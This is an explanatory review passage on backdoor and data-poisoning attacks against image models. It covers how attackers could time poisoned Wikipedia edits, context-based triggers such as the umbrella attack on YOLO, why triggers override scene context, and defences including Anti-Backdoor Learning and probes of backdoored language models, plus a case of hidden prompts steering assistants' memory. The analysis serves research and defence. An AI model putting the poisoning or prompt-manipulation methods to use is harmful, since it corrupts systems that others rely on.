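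An attacker has less time on websites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, where volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But training sets use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and a bad edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in it for good. Carlini and colleagues found that the timing of these snapshots is predictable, so an attacker could edit a page just before one. The risk is mainly to language models, although some image datasets also list many pictures from Wikipedia articles.

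Crowd workers can change labels but usually not images. A dishonest worker would need a trigger that already occurs in some of the images, such as a particular hat, and would mislabel only those. COCO makes this difficult by assigning several workers to each image, a protection that datasets with one worker per image lack.

An employee or contractor who prepares the data has an advantage because they may be able to add both images and labels. Chen and colleagues argue that one dishonest member of a data-collection team would be enough for their attack, which needs only a few dozen images. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a risk for language models too, but note that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the public web.

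An attacker who supplies a pretrained model controls its whole training set, so there is no limit on the number or rate of poisoned images. That makes the 70% rate used for *DETOUR* feasible. Reese and colleagues describe public datasets and third-party models as a major weakness because no single organization can fully check the outside material it uses.

### Known cases

Researchers built every working image backdoor described so far, from the Post-it note to the blue T-shirt. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset of any kind.

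They also searched for signs of such an attack by looking for domains that had changed owners and now served different images from those in the original dataset. In CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one such domain, whose new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed in some way by August 2022. The team examined a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

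This is reasonable evidence that nobody had used expired domains on a large scale against those two datasets by then. It doesn't cover insiders, downloaded models or the years since. A victim could also use a poisoned model for years without noticing the backdoor. None of this work confirms an image backdoor outside research, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

There is better evidence that people will tamper with AI systems for profit. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft found 50 different hidden prompts from 31 companies in a 60-day review of links in email traffic. The companies put the prompts behind "summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants recommend their brands. The prompts targeted the assistants' stored memory and did not involve poisoned training data or images.

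## What image models do with context

A model seems to ignore context when it labels someone in a bus queue "teddy bear", since anyone who looked at the rest of the picture would know the label was wrong. "Ignores context" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

### Three meanings of "ignores context"

The boldest claim is that the surroundings have no effect on the label. If *o* stands for the object's pixels, *s* for everything around them and *f* for the model, this means

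$$f(o,s) = f(o,s') \quad \text{for all surroundings } s \text{ and } s'$$

To test this, paste the same object onto different backgrounds. A single changed label disproves it.

A more modest claim is that the model uses the surroundings only as statistical cues, as when a model associates cows with grass. Such a model should do worse on objects in unusual places and better than chance on pictures with the object cut out.

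The remaining claim is that the model doesn't check whether its answer makes sense in the scene. A checking step would compare the finished labels with each other and with the setting, then revise or flag any that clash. This is hard to test from behaviour alone, because context cues can have a similar effect. If teddy bears rarely appear on streets in the training images, a street may lower the "teddy bear" score even if the model has no checking step. The evidence therefore has to come from the model's design as well as from its confident but absurd answers.

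A model can depend heavily on its surroundings and still check nothing.

### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial image-tagging service on three photographs of cows. For cows in a pasture, its top label was "cow", with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

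The main experiment in "Recognition in Terra Incognita" used camera traps, which automatically photograph passing animals. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on new photographs from the same places and from nine others. It mislabelled 19.06% of the animals in the familiar places and 41.04% in the new ones, although the mix of species was similar.

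Background is probably not the only reason. Even with each photograph cropped to the animal's bounding box, the error rate more than doubled, from 8.14% to 19.56%. Some background remains inside a box, but the places also differed in lighting, camera type and viewing angle.

Faster R-CNN performed better, with an mAP of about 77% in familiar places and 71% in new ones. However, the paper's only stated criterion for a correct detection is that the box is in the right place, and finding an animal is probably easier than identifying its species.

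Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (*Noise or Signal*, 2020) isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the objects into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. ResNet-50, a common convolutional classifier, was 82.3% accurate when the new background came from a photograph of the same class and 76.3% accurate when it came from a random class. The pasting was the same in both tests, so the six-point gap comes from what the background showed. The gap was 8 to 14 points for the other ImageNet models and 13 to 22 points for models trained only on the nine classes.

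Some cases are much worse than these averages. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier output the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background made a model label 52% of the other objects "insect".

The team also estimates that the model needs the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. This estimate is probably too high, because it counts every image the model got right originally and wrong after the swap, and cutting and pasting causes some errors by itself.

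Training a classifier on images with randomly swapped backgrounds removed most of its dependence on the background. The resulting model was 17.3 points more accurate on objects with random backgrounds, and only 15% accurate on backgrounds alone, where guessing would give 11%. It was also less accurate on ordinary photographs. Classifiers therefore seem to learn to use the background only when it predicts the label in training.

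### An elephant in the living room

Other objects are also part of the context. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and ran a version of Faster R-CNN on the result. Depending on where the elephant stood, the detector found it, missed it or labelled it a chair. With the elephant present, the detector also stopped detecting a cup and a book, and relabelled a chair as a couch.

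To see how common such effects were, the researchers moved a pasted object across each of 29 images in 5-pixel steps. At each position, they compared the detector's boxes for the original objects with its boxes from before the pasting. They counted a position as disturbed if the average overlap between matching boxes was below 0.5. Missing boxes lowered the average.

The pasted object disturbed the output at 20.6% of positions, but this fell to 4.5% when the team excluded positions where it covered part of a detected object. Most of the disturbance therefore came from covering detected objects. The remaining effect is small, and the unnaturally sharp edges of pasted objects may account for some of it, but it suggests that a detector's output for one object can depend on another object elsewhere in the picture.

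A test on a single photograph separates the effects of nearby and distant pixels. YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blanking everything outside the cat's bounding box made no difference, but also blanking the parts of the box that weren't cat changed the label to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog".

In another image, the version of Faster R-CNN from the living-room test labelled a cow's foot "remote" when the foot was near a television. A television is a reasonable cue for a remote control, but checking the label would have ruled it out, because the object was at the end of a cow's leg.

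### Patches without arrangement

Using the surroundings doesn't require any grasp of how the parts of a picture fit together. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built classifiers called BagNets that cannot take arrangement into account. A BagNet scores each small patch of the image separately for every class, then averages the scores:

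$$z_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_k(q_i)$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is one of the *n* patches, *s<sub>k</sub>* is its score for class *k*, and *z<sub>k</sub>* is the score for the whole image. Rearranging the patches does not change the average. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

With patches 33 pixels wide, the BagNet ranked the correct class among its top five, out of 1,000, for 87.6% of images. This fell to 80.5% with patches 17 pixels wide, about the same as AlexNet's result.

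BagNets still use context. They often recognized the tench, a large fish, from fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for photographs.

This success shows that local cues are enough to do well on ImageNet, but not that other classifiers work the same way. The evidence for VGG-16 is more direct. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images to destroy their overall shapes while keeping their local textures. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though people found the scrambled images much harder. They also masked patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. If a model ignores how distant parts relate, the effects of masking each patch should add up to the effect of masking them all. For VGG-16 they nearly did when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between patches,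 so the comparison with a bag of patches fits them less well than it fits VGG-16.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and varied how closely the object's class was related to the background's original class. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least related pairs than for the most related. When shown only the background, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, out of 1,000 possible classes.

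The team measured how related two classes are by how similar their internal representations are in trained classifiers. The steady decline in accuracy also appeared with measures taken from separately trained vision models, but not with measures based on language or on a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts. This fits the idea that backgrounds act as visual cues, because accuracy tended to follow visual similarity, as classifiers represent it, rather than what makes sense together. The trend reversed for some backgrounds, especially those showing human surroundings, and the team can't yet explain why.

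Detectors mostly miss out-of-place objects rather than mislabel them. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved objects from COCO photographs onto new backgrounds and tested five detectors, from Faster R-CNN to the recent YOLO26 and RF-DETR. The number of missed objects rose by 90–227%. False alarms fell by 33–61%, which is partly to be expected because the team chose backgrounds without detectable objects.

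To measure how well an object fits a scene, they used normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\text{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log P(o,p)}$$

*P*(*o*) is the share of images that contain the object, *P*(*p*) is the share that show the type of place, and *P*(*o*,*p*) is the share with both. If 10% of images contain a dog, 10% show a park and 5% show both, the NPMI is 0.54. If only 1% show both, the share expected by chance, the NPMI is 0.

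In the fifth of scenes that fit their objects worst, the share of objects for which the detector produced any well-placed candidate box fell by 22.5%. Where a candidate box still existed, its confidence fell by only 3.34% on average. An unexpected background therefore harms detection mainly by preventing the detector from proposing the object.

The researchers also tested unedited COCO photographs, where pasting errors could not affect the results. Average precision was 23–35% lower for objects in the least expected places than for those in the middle fifth of the expectedness ranking. It was also 6–14% lower for objects in the most expected places. The team suggests that detectors learn narrow associations with lighting and layout. Typical scenes in real photographs may also be more crowded, which could lower precision, but precision fell similarly for single pasted objects.

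Models that combine vision and language can make the opposite error and rely too much on context. In *ORIC* (2025), Li, Ling and colleagues asked such models whether certain objects were in an image. GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball that wasn't there on a baseball field. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 100 on 50 ordinary questions. It fell to 60.79 when the team kept the same images but asked about objects that were present but fitted the scene badly, or absent ones that fitted it well.

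Context may not explain the whole drop. Li and colleagues attribute all of it to context because the images were identical, but the new questions were about different objects, some of which may have been harder to see. Their larger benchmark doesn't settle this either, because it draws the unexpected objects from the smaller half of those in each image. GPT-5 scored 78.61 on that benchmark, and newer models may do better.

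### What the label on a box can depend on

The design of a detector explains why distant pixels can matter. In a convolutional network, each unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its value. For a stack of *L* layers, its width in pixels is

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{m=1}^{l-1}s_m$$

*k<sub>l</sub>* is the width of the filters in layer *l*, and *s<sub>m</sub>* is the number of pixels or units that layer *m*'s filters move at each step. Three layers of 3-pixel-wide filters that move by one at each step have a receptive field 7 pixels wide, or 15 pixels wide if they move by two. In a network with dozens of layers, the receptive field can cover most of the image. Brendel and Bethge kept BagNets local by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3-pixel filters with 1-pixel filters, which add nothing to the sum.

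Faster R-CNN labels each rectangular box using the features inside it. Some of those features describe background, because objects are rarely rectangular. The features also have receptive fields that extend beyond the box. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this mixing of the object with its surroundings is probably the main cause of the errors they found, including the cat labelled "zebra".

Transformers mix information more directly, through attention. Each patch's new representation is a weighted sum of information from all the patches, and the network computes the weights from the image. Detectors based on DETR also mix information between the representations of candidate objects before labeling them, so they can learn that a cup is more likely near a table.

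A model with access to the whole image may still combine the information poorly. Bersch and colleagues examined ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that classifies an image from a single summary of all its patches. In some of its errors, many individual patches indicated the correct object, but the summary favoured another class. The correct class was still among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes swapped the top two answers, based partly on how tightly clustered their supporting patches were, raised accuracy by 5.7 points. However, the team chose and tested the rule on the same images.

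After labelling, standard detectors do little more than filter the boxes. They discard those with low confidence, and many then apply non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicates by deleting any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. Neither step tests whether a label fits the scene, such as "teddy bear" for a figure waiting for a bus.

Rosenfeld and colleagues note that explicit reasoning about which objects belong together, and where, was popular in older vision systems but is uncommon in modern detectors. A modern network may still learn to give implausible labels lower scores, but it would learn this from the training labels, which an attacker can change.

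### A trigger made of context

*CIS-BA*, from December 2025, tests whether a poisoned model can learn to depend on context. Its main trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker changes only labels, not pixels, so the training images must already contain the trigger.

A program finds suitable images by comparing the boxes around people and umbrellas. The top edge of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's left and right edges must lie between the umbrella's. For example, with coordinates in the order left, top, right, bottom, (person, 120, 40, 220, 240) and (umbrella, 90, 20, 250, 80) meet the rule. A closed umbrella at the same person's side, at (umbrella, 230, 100, 260, 230), does not.

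The researchers found 1,779 such images among COCO's 118,287 training images. They changed the people's labels to "stop sign" and fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on the whole set. YOLOv3's mAP on clean images fell from 68.86% to 67.96%.

They then filmed people moving umbrellas in and out of the trigger position. When the position met the rule, the average ASR was 97.96% for YOLOv3 and 96.56% for YOLOv8. When it didn't, the backdoor misfired in only 1.13% and 3.92% of frames. The backdoor therefore depended on the umbrella's position relative to the person, not just its presence in the picture. In one photograph with three people, only the person under an umbrella got a high "stop sign" score.

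This is good evidence that poisoned labels can teach a detector to use context, but weaker evidence that the detector represents the relation between two objects. The rule guarantees that the umbrella's box overlaps the person's, so the model may have learned a single visual pattern, such as fabric directly above a head. In the least reliable video, the errors occurred at positions close to the rule's limits, which would fit a learned pattern with imprecise boundaries. Tests with awnings or very large hats could help distinguish the two explanations.

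The paper offers the detector's internal outputs as further evidence. YOLOv3 makes predictions on several grids, and the backdoor was visible on the 40-by-40 grid but not on the finer 80-by-80 grid. The paper says this is probably because the finer cells' receptive fields are too small to include both person and umbrella. A simpler explanation is that YOLOv3 uses its finest grid mainly for small objects, so a person who fills much of the picture might not be detected there with or without an umbrella. The finest grid also receives information from the coarser ones, so its cells draw on a wider area of the image than their size suggests.

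In another version of the attack, the researchers relabelled the people as "stop sign" and their umbrellas as "boat". YOLOv3 then mislabelled both in 99.99% of the trigger frames, all filmed indoors. The detector had learned to respond to how two objects were arranged, but none of its steps rejected a boat above a stop sign in a room.

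## Why the trigger outweighs the rest of the picture

If image models use context, a bus queue ought to count against labelling one of the people in it "teddy bear". An argument with four premises explains why it doesn't count for enough:

1. Training rewards a model only for matching the labels.
2. In the poisoned data, the trigger predicts the target class almost perfectly.
3. The trigger is simpler than any natural object and looks much the same in every image.
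4. Nothing in training penalizes an implausible scene.

If the premises hold, the model will give the trigger enough weight to override everything else in the picture. The evidence is stronger for some premises than for others, and the conclusion fits classifiers better than detectors.

### How much weight is enough

A hypothetical classifier with only two classes gives a photograph of a man scores of 8 for "person" and 1 for "teddy bear". If the man puts on a bull's-eye, the "teddy bear" score rises by 12. A street in the background lowers that score by 1, because teddy bears are rare on streets.

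| Picture | "Person" score | "Teddy bear" score | Softmax result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 8 | 1 | 99.9% "person" |
| Man with bull's-eye | 8 | 13 | 99.3% "teddy bear" |
| Man with bull's-eye on a street | 8 | 12 | 98.2% "teddy bear" |

The street divides the odds of "teddy bear" against "person" by about 2.7 (*e*¹), while the trigger multiplies them by about 163,000 (*e*¹²). This model uses the street as a cue, but the street would have to lower the score by more than 5, instead of 1, to make "person" the likelier label again.

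These scores are invented, but the cross-entropy rule explains why training would make the trigger's contribution so large. Before the model has learned anything about the bull's-eye, it gives a poisoned photograph of the man a "teddy bear" probability of 0.1%, so training on that photograph gives the "teddy bear" score an upward push of 0.999, almost the maximum of 1. Once the trigger adds 7, the two scores are equal and the push is still 0.5. The push doesn't fall below 0.01 until the trigger adds nearly 12.

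Every poisoned image of this kind shows a person and a bull's-eye and is labeled "teddy bear". The model can match that label only if the bull's-eye outweighs the person, so the wrong labels alone explain much of why the trigger overrides the rest of the image. Clean-label attacks use training images without this conflict between content and label, which is consistent with how weakly models learned a trigger stamped on ordinary pictures of birds.

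### Any rule that fits the labels will do

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of neural networks come from learning shortcuts. To illustrate, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but could only guess when the positions changed.

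At least three features predicted those labels: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the labels favours shape over the other two, though a person would assume that the labels referred to shape.

In a real case that looks even more like a backdoor, a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use the rate of pneumonia there in its predictions. Like a bull's-eye on a person, the token was small and had nothing to do with the disease, but nobody had planted it to fool the model.

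Besides the labels, Geirhos and colleagues list four influences on which rule a network learns: the network's design, the choice of training data, the loss function and the method of adjusting the weights. A convolutional network, for instance, could not have used position to separate the stars from the moons. The fact that training rewards only a match with the labels therefore doesn't explain why a model would learn the trigger rather than another rule that fits.

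A backdoor also differs from most shortcuts because the model learns it alongside the intended rule. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes "unlearnable examples", which are training images with added noise. A network can learn these so easily that it then performs terribly on ordinary images. A backdoor attacker has to avoid this result. If only 1% of the images contain a bull's-eye, the model still has to learn what people and teddy bears look like to match the labels on the other 99%.

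### An almost perfect clue

In the earlier example with 10,000 images, all 100 images with a bull's-eye had the label "teddy bear". Even if two clean photographs also showed a person wearing a bull's-eye, 98% of images with the pattern would still have that label. Few natural features predict a label so reliably. Grass, for example, often appears with cows, but also with horses, sheep and footballers.

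*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that the distinction between a trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial without a further assumption, so it formally assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is strong in this sense if the model's response to it grows quickly as more training examples contain it. The paper justifies the assumption on the grounds that any stronger feature would make a better trigger. This is a sensible starting point for a defence, but it is not evidence that planted triggers are stronger than every natural feature.

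### Simple features and constant ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks prefer simple features even when complex ones are just as useful. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. A feature is very simple if one cut-off separates the classes, and more complex if the classes alternate in five bands, which takes four cut-offs.

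In one experiment, each image was a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. Four standard convolutional networks trained on these images all reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had almost no effect on accuracy, while swapping the digits reduced the networks to guessing. The photographs were useful on their own, since one of the four designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained only on them.

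These networks could ignore part of the picture entirely because every training image contained a digit. But a model that looked only for a bull's-eye would fail on most of a poisoned training set.

Another of their experiments suggests that a trigger doesn't need to predict the label perfectly. One simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, and several complex features predicted it every time. The networks relied only on the simple feature and were about 95% accurate. When the simple feature was missing from the data, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

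Shah and colleagues built these datasets for their experiments and only conjecture that their results hold more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the evidence for such extreme bias comes from partly artificial data, because there is no general, rigorous definition of a "feature". They define the term and give a proof, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The milder claim that networks learn simple functions before complex ones has broader support. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites several studies that found this.

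A competition on interpreting image models offers a more direct comparison between triggers and natural objects. Reese and colleagues list the 16 backdoors that its organizers planted in a single ResNet-50 classifier:

| Kind of trigger | Examples | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (4 triggers) | Smiley emoji, green star | 92.0% | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Texture or "style" (4) | Jaguar, wood grain | 82.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
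| Natural object (8) | Fork, apple, potted plant | 17.6% | 42.8% | 32.9% |

Forks and potted plants vary in shape, colour and angle, whereas a green star looks much the same each time. We would expect this gap if a consistent appearance helps a trigger work. But the evidence comes from one model, and the list doesn't give the number of poisoned images for each trigger, so the natural objects may have had fewer.

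Using the same trigger every time can also limit an attack. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, point out that most attacks keep the trigger's appearance and position the same in training and testing. They show that such attacks are vulnerable when the trigger in testing differs from the one in training. For example, one trigger in *DETOUR* rarely worked outside one corner of the image.

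### How quickly a network learns the trigger

If the trigger is easier to learn than natural objects, the loss on poisoned images should fall first. Li, Koren and colleagues tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021). They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on clean and poisoned images separately. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for all nine attacks, and for six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. It also tended to fall faster for attacks with a higher attack success rate.

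The same poisoned image can have a high loss before a model learns the trigger and a very low one soon afterwards. Tsipras and colleagues could find some poisoned images by looking for a high loss because they computed it with a classifier trained only on clean images, which had not learned the trigger.

The comparison somewhat favors the trigger over natural objects. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 5,000 images are poisoned, as many as in a whole class of CIFAR-10, and they usually share one label. The clean images are spread across ten classes, and some are difficult for any model. The experiment therefore shows that networks learn a common trigger quickly, but not how much of that speed comes from the trigger's simplicity.

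Li and colleagues built a defence on this difference in speed. They first considered simply deleting the images with the lowest loss early in training, but some poisoned images keep a high loss, and some attacks work with as few as 50 or 100 images. If the developer waits longer, many clean images have a low loss too. Their method instead widens the gap. For the first 20 passes through the data, it uses the loss

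$$L_{\text{early}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{sign}(\ell_i - \gamma)\,\ell_i$$

where *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the ordinary loss on image *i* and *γ* is 0.5. An image has a loss of 0.5 when the model gives its label a probability of 61%. Below that point the sign becomes negative, so training pushes the image's loss back up. This keeps the clean images from settling at a low loss, while many poisoned ones drop below the threshold anyway.

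The program then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes, it lowers the average loss on the other 99% and raises it on the set-aside images:

$$L_{\text{late}} = \bar{\ell}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{set aside}}$$

Even if all 500 set-aside images are poisoned, 4,500 other poisoned images stay in the training set. The method can still work because the model learns the same link between trigger and label from all the poisoned images, so breaking that link on a few of them also breaks it on the rest.

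Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the two-stage defense cut the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%, while clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.55% to 84.76%. A model trained normally on unpoisoned data had a clean accuracy of 89.12%, so the paper's claim that the defended models perform just as well is overstated. The defended models were also trained with random cropping, flipping and masking, which the undefended ones were not. Those changes can weaken a trigger, so the two-stage method may not account for all of the drop in attack success.

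The defence did worst against triggers that are less like a fixed sticker. It left an ASR of 16.23% for a blended trigger, 18.46% for one that changes from image to image, and 29.81% for the Composite Backdoor Attack. Li and colleagues suspect that blended triggers are harder to separate because they resemble patterns in clean photographs. When 70% of the training set was poisoned, the defence still reduced the ASR of the basic *BadNets* attack to 5.02%, but left that of the changing trigger at 69.36%.

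Without the defence, however, the blended trigger and the changing trigger both had an ASR of 100%. A trigger therefore doesn't have to be simple or look the same in every image to override the rest of the picture, although both qualities make it easier to learn and to isolate.

### Room for a second rule

A model with little spare capacity might be able to fit the poisoned labels only by getting worse at ordinary images. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when a model can avoid this. They define the "memorization capacity" of a type of model as the number of separate groups of unusual inputs it can label in any way while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly.

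They prove that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least one for the kinds of trigger available to the attacker, and that no attack can fully succeed if it is zero. With a capacity of *k*, the attacker can plant *k* triggers at once. They describe the result as "learning two classifiers in one".

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose a positive total means "person" and a negative total means "teddy bear", and one corner pixel is always black, with a value of 0, in ordinary images. The weight on that pixel has no effect on those images, so an attacker's poisoned images can drive it to −20 without changing clean accuracy. Setting the pixel to 1 in an image of a person then changes a total of 8 to −12, and the classifier labels the image "teddy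 bear".

If ordinary images vary in only *s* of *d* directions, the capacity is at least *d* − *s*. For example, 784-pixel images that vary in 600 directions leave room for at least 184 triggers. When there are enough spare directions, an attacker doesn't need to know which they are, because a randomly chosen trigger will probably work. But if ordinary images fill every direction, a linear classifier's capacity can be zero, since any change to its weights would mislabel some of those images.

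In these proofs, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean ones. This agrees with Carlini and Terzis's result for image-caption models, at least above their minimum number of poisoned pairs. Their smallest network never learned the backdoor, which also fits the idea that a model needs spare capacity to learn one.

The theory covers only problems with two classes and a learner that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the training set. Manoj and Blum don't compute the capacity of a large image network, and their proofs don't show that gradient descent will use whatever capacity the network has. The proofs still make it plausible that a big network can learn the trigger without losing accuracy on images of people, which is half of what a backdoor requires.

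According to the same theory, a developer can check for poisoning by training a model to give the correct label even when any trigger from a list of possible ones is added to an image. If enough of the dataset is poisoned, no model can do this and also fit the dataset's labels, so the loss stays high. In a test on MNIST, the loss rose with the share of poisoned images. The check only works if the developer knows the possible triggers in advance.

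### The loss has no term for the scene

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the label and the model's scores. If a photo of someone in a bus queue is labeled "teddy bear", the loss does not penalize the model for giving that answer.

Geirhos and colleagues trace this to discriminative learning, in which a model learns only to tell classes apart. Such a model can use any feature that reliably separates the classes, and it doesn't learn what realistic examples look like. Their example is a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, which standard networks label as an elephant. Texture alone is usually enough to separate cats from elephants in ordinary photographs, so training does little to make a network combine it with shape.

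The trained model can still penalize an odd scene indirectly, as when the street took 1 off the "teddy bear" score. It learns that penalty from the labels of clean images. The poisoned images also show streets, offices and beaches, but they are all labeled "teddy bear", so training on them tends to reduce any penalty large enough to stop the trigger from working in those places. If an attacker poisoned only indoor photographs, the backdoor might be less reliable outdoors.

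The premise also describes standard training practice rather than neural networks in general. Geirhos and colleagues say that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it finds a simple predictor, and they cite a modified loss that forces the network to use all available information.

### Signs of the trigger inside the model

In the softmax example, the trigger adds a fixed amount to one score. If real models work similarly, some internal quantity should rise when the trigger appears. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* reports finding a single direction in the network's activations, the values that its layers compute, that represents the trigger. The trigger was known in each case. Changing the activations along that direction, or making corresponding changes to the weights, made the backdoor behaviour stronger or weaker. This held for several datasets and attacks.

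The researchers intervened instead of only observing, so this is good evidence that the direction helps cause the wrong label. The result fits the additive account well. But the network processes a fixed patch differently from a faint trigger spread over the whole image, so one simple account may not explain both triggers.

Reese and colleagues report two similar investigations, both on language models. One used linear probes, which place each input's activations on a line between the average for inputs that set off the backdoor and the average for those that don't. They tested probes on every layer of 40 models. For each backdoor, they took the best layer's AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random input that sets off the backdoor above a random one that doesn't. These AUCs averaged 0.935, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Performance generally levelled off after the fourth of 32 layers.

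A probe can do this well by recognizing the trigger phrase, whether or not the model uses the same direction to choose its output. The team partly controlled for this by adding the last word of the trigger to the clean texts, but a probe could still have learned to recognize the whole phrase.

The other investigation used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features that people can often interpret. The team compared one clean model with one poisoned model whose trigger was the word "playfully". They looked for a change in the active features that occurred only with the trigger, but harmless text produced similar changes, so they could not conclude that the method had found a feature for the backdoor. None of the language-model results shows how an image model weighs a trigger against a person.

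### The bull's-eye that worked only on people

According to Drenkow and colleagues, the bull's-eye had no effect on any object except a person. This is a serious objection to the additive picture. If a car scores 8 for "car" and 1 for "teddy bear", a bull's-eye that adds 12 to "teddy bear" will relabel the car too, again with a probability of 99.3%. The APL model's output must therefore have depended on the combination of person and pattern.

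A network can compute a conjunction very easily. Let *p* be 1 if there is a person and 0 if not, and let *b* be 1 if there is a bull's-eye and 0 if not. A single unit can then compute

$$h = \max(0,\; p + b - 1)$$

which is 1 only when both are present. If the model adds 12*h* to the "teddy bear" score, the man with the bull's-eye gets 13 and the car with the bull's-eye stays at 1. Standard networks contain huge numbers of units like this one, which add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero.

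The remedy described earlier, adding correctly labelled images of other objects with a bull's-eye, teaches the model such a conjunction. Suppose the training set has 100 of these images and 100 poisoned images of people. Only half of the images with a bull's-eye are then labelled "teddy bear", but all of those that also show a person are. A model that gave "teddy bear" a probability of 50% whenever it found a bull's-eye would have a loss of at least 0.69 on each of the 200 images, so training would favour the conjunction. Drenkow and colleagues don't say whether their training set contained images like these.

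The reported label changes do not prove that the model contained a unit like *h*. Suppose instead that the bull's-eye subtracts 12 from the "person" score and adds 5 to the "teddy bear" score. The man then scores −4 for "person" and 6 for "teddy bear", so his label changes. The car keeps its label, which scores 8 against 6 for "teddy bear". Fixed changes to several scores can therefore produce the same labels as a conjunction in some cases.

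Fixed additions to the class scores, the same for every image, can't explain the digit experiment in *BadNets*, where the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up. To turn a 3 into a 4, the trigger would have to add more to the score for 4 than to the score for 3. To turn a 4 into a 5, it would have to add more for 5 than for 4, and so on up to 9. If a 9 becomes a 0, it would also have to add more for 0 than for 9, and no ten numbers can meet all these conditions.

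The competition model in Reese and colleagues' list suggests that tying a trigger to one class lowers its success rate only a little. Four of the model's patch and texture triggers were each meant to work on images of a single class, such as a green star that made the model label wallets as orangutans. These four had attack success rates of 82.0–98.0%, compared with 93.3–100% for the four meant to work on any image. The list doesn't show how often the green star activated the backdoor on images of things other than wallets.

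The model does all this without reasoning about the scene. The unit *h* has no input for the bus queue, so it would give the same result in a bedroom or on a beach. In a conjunction, the visible person is one of the two conditions that produce the label "teddy bear", whereas a system that checked its answer would treat the person as a reason to doubt that label.

Geirhos and colleagues warn against crediting models with more than this. They describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they appeared to be telling subtle colours apart. Adapting a rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, the team advises against explaining a result by a high-level ability if a shortcut explains it adequately. A weighted sum of two features is enough to explain the bull's-eye.

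### When the true label survives

In the softmax example, "teddy bear" and "person" compete for one place because a classifier returns a single label. A detector has many candidate boxes, and any competition between labels takes place within each box.

This is how the detectors in Dunnett and colleagues' experiments with regional misclassification could give one object both its true class and the target class. In those cases, the trigger had not outweighed the object's own features. If a detector scores each class independently, even a single box can keep both labels, because a "person" score of 8 gives a probability of 99.97% no matter how much the trigger adds to the "teddy bear" score.

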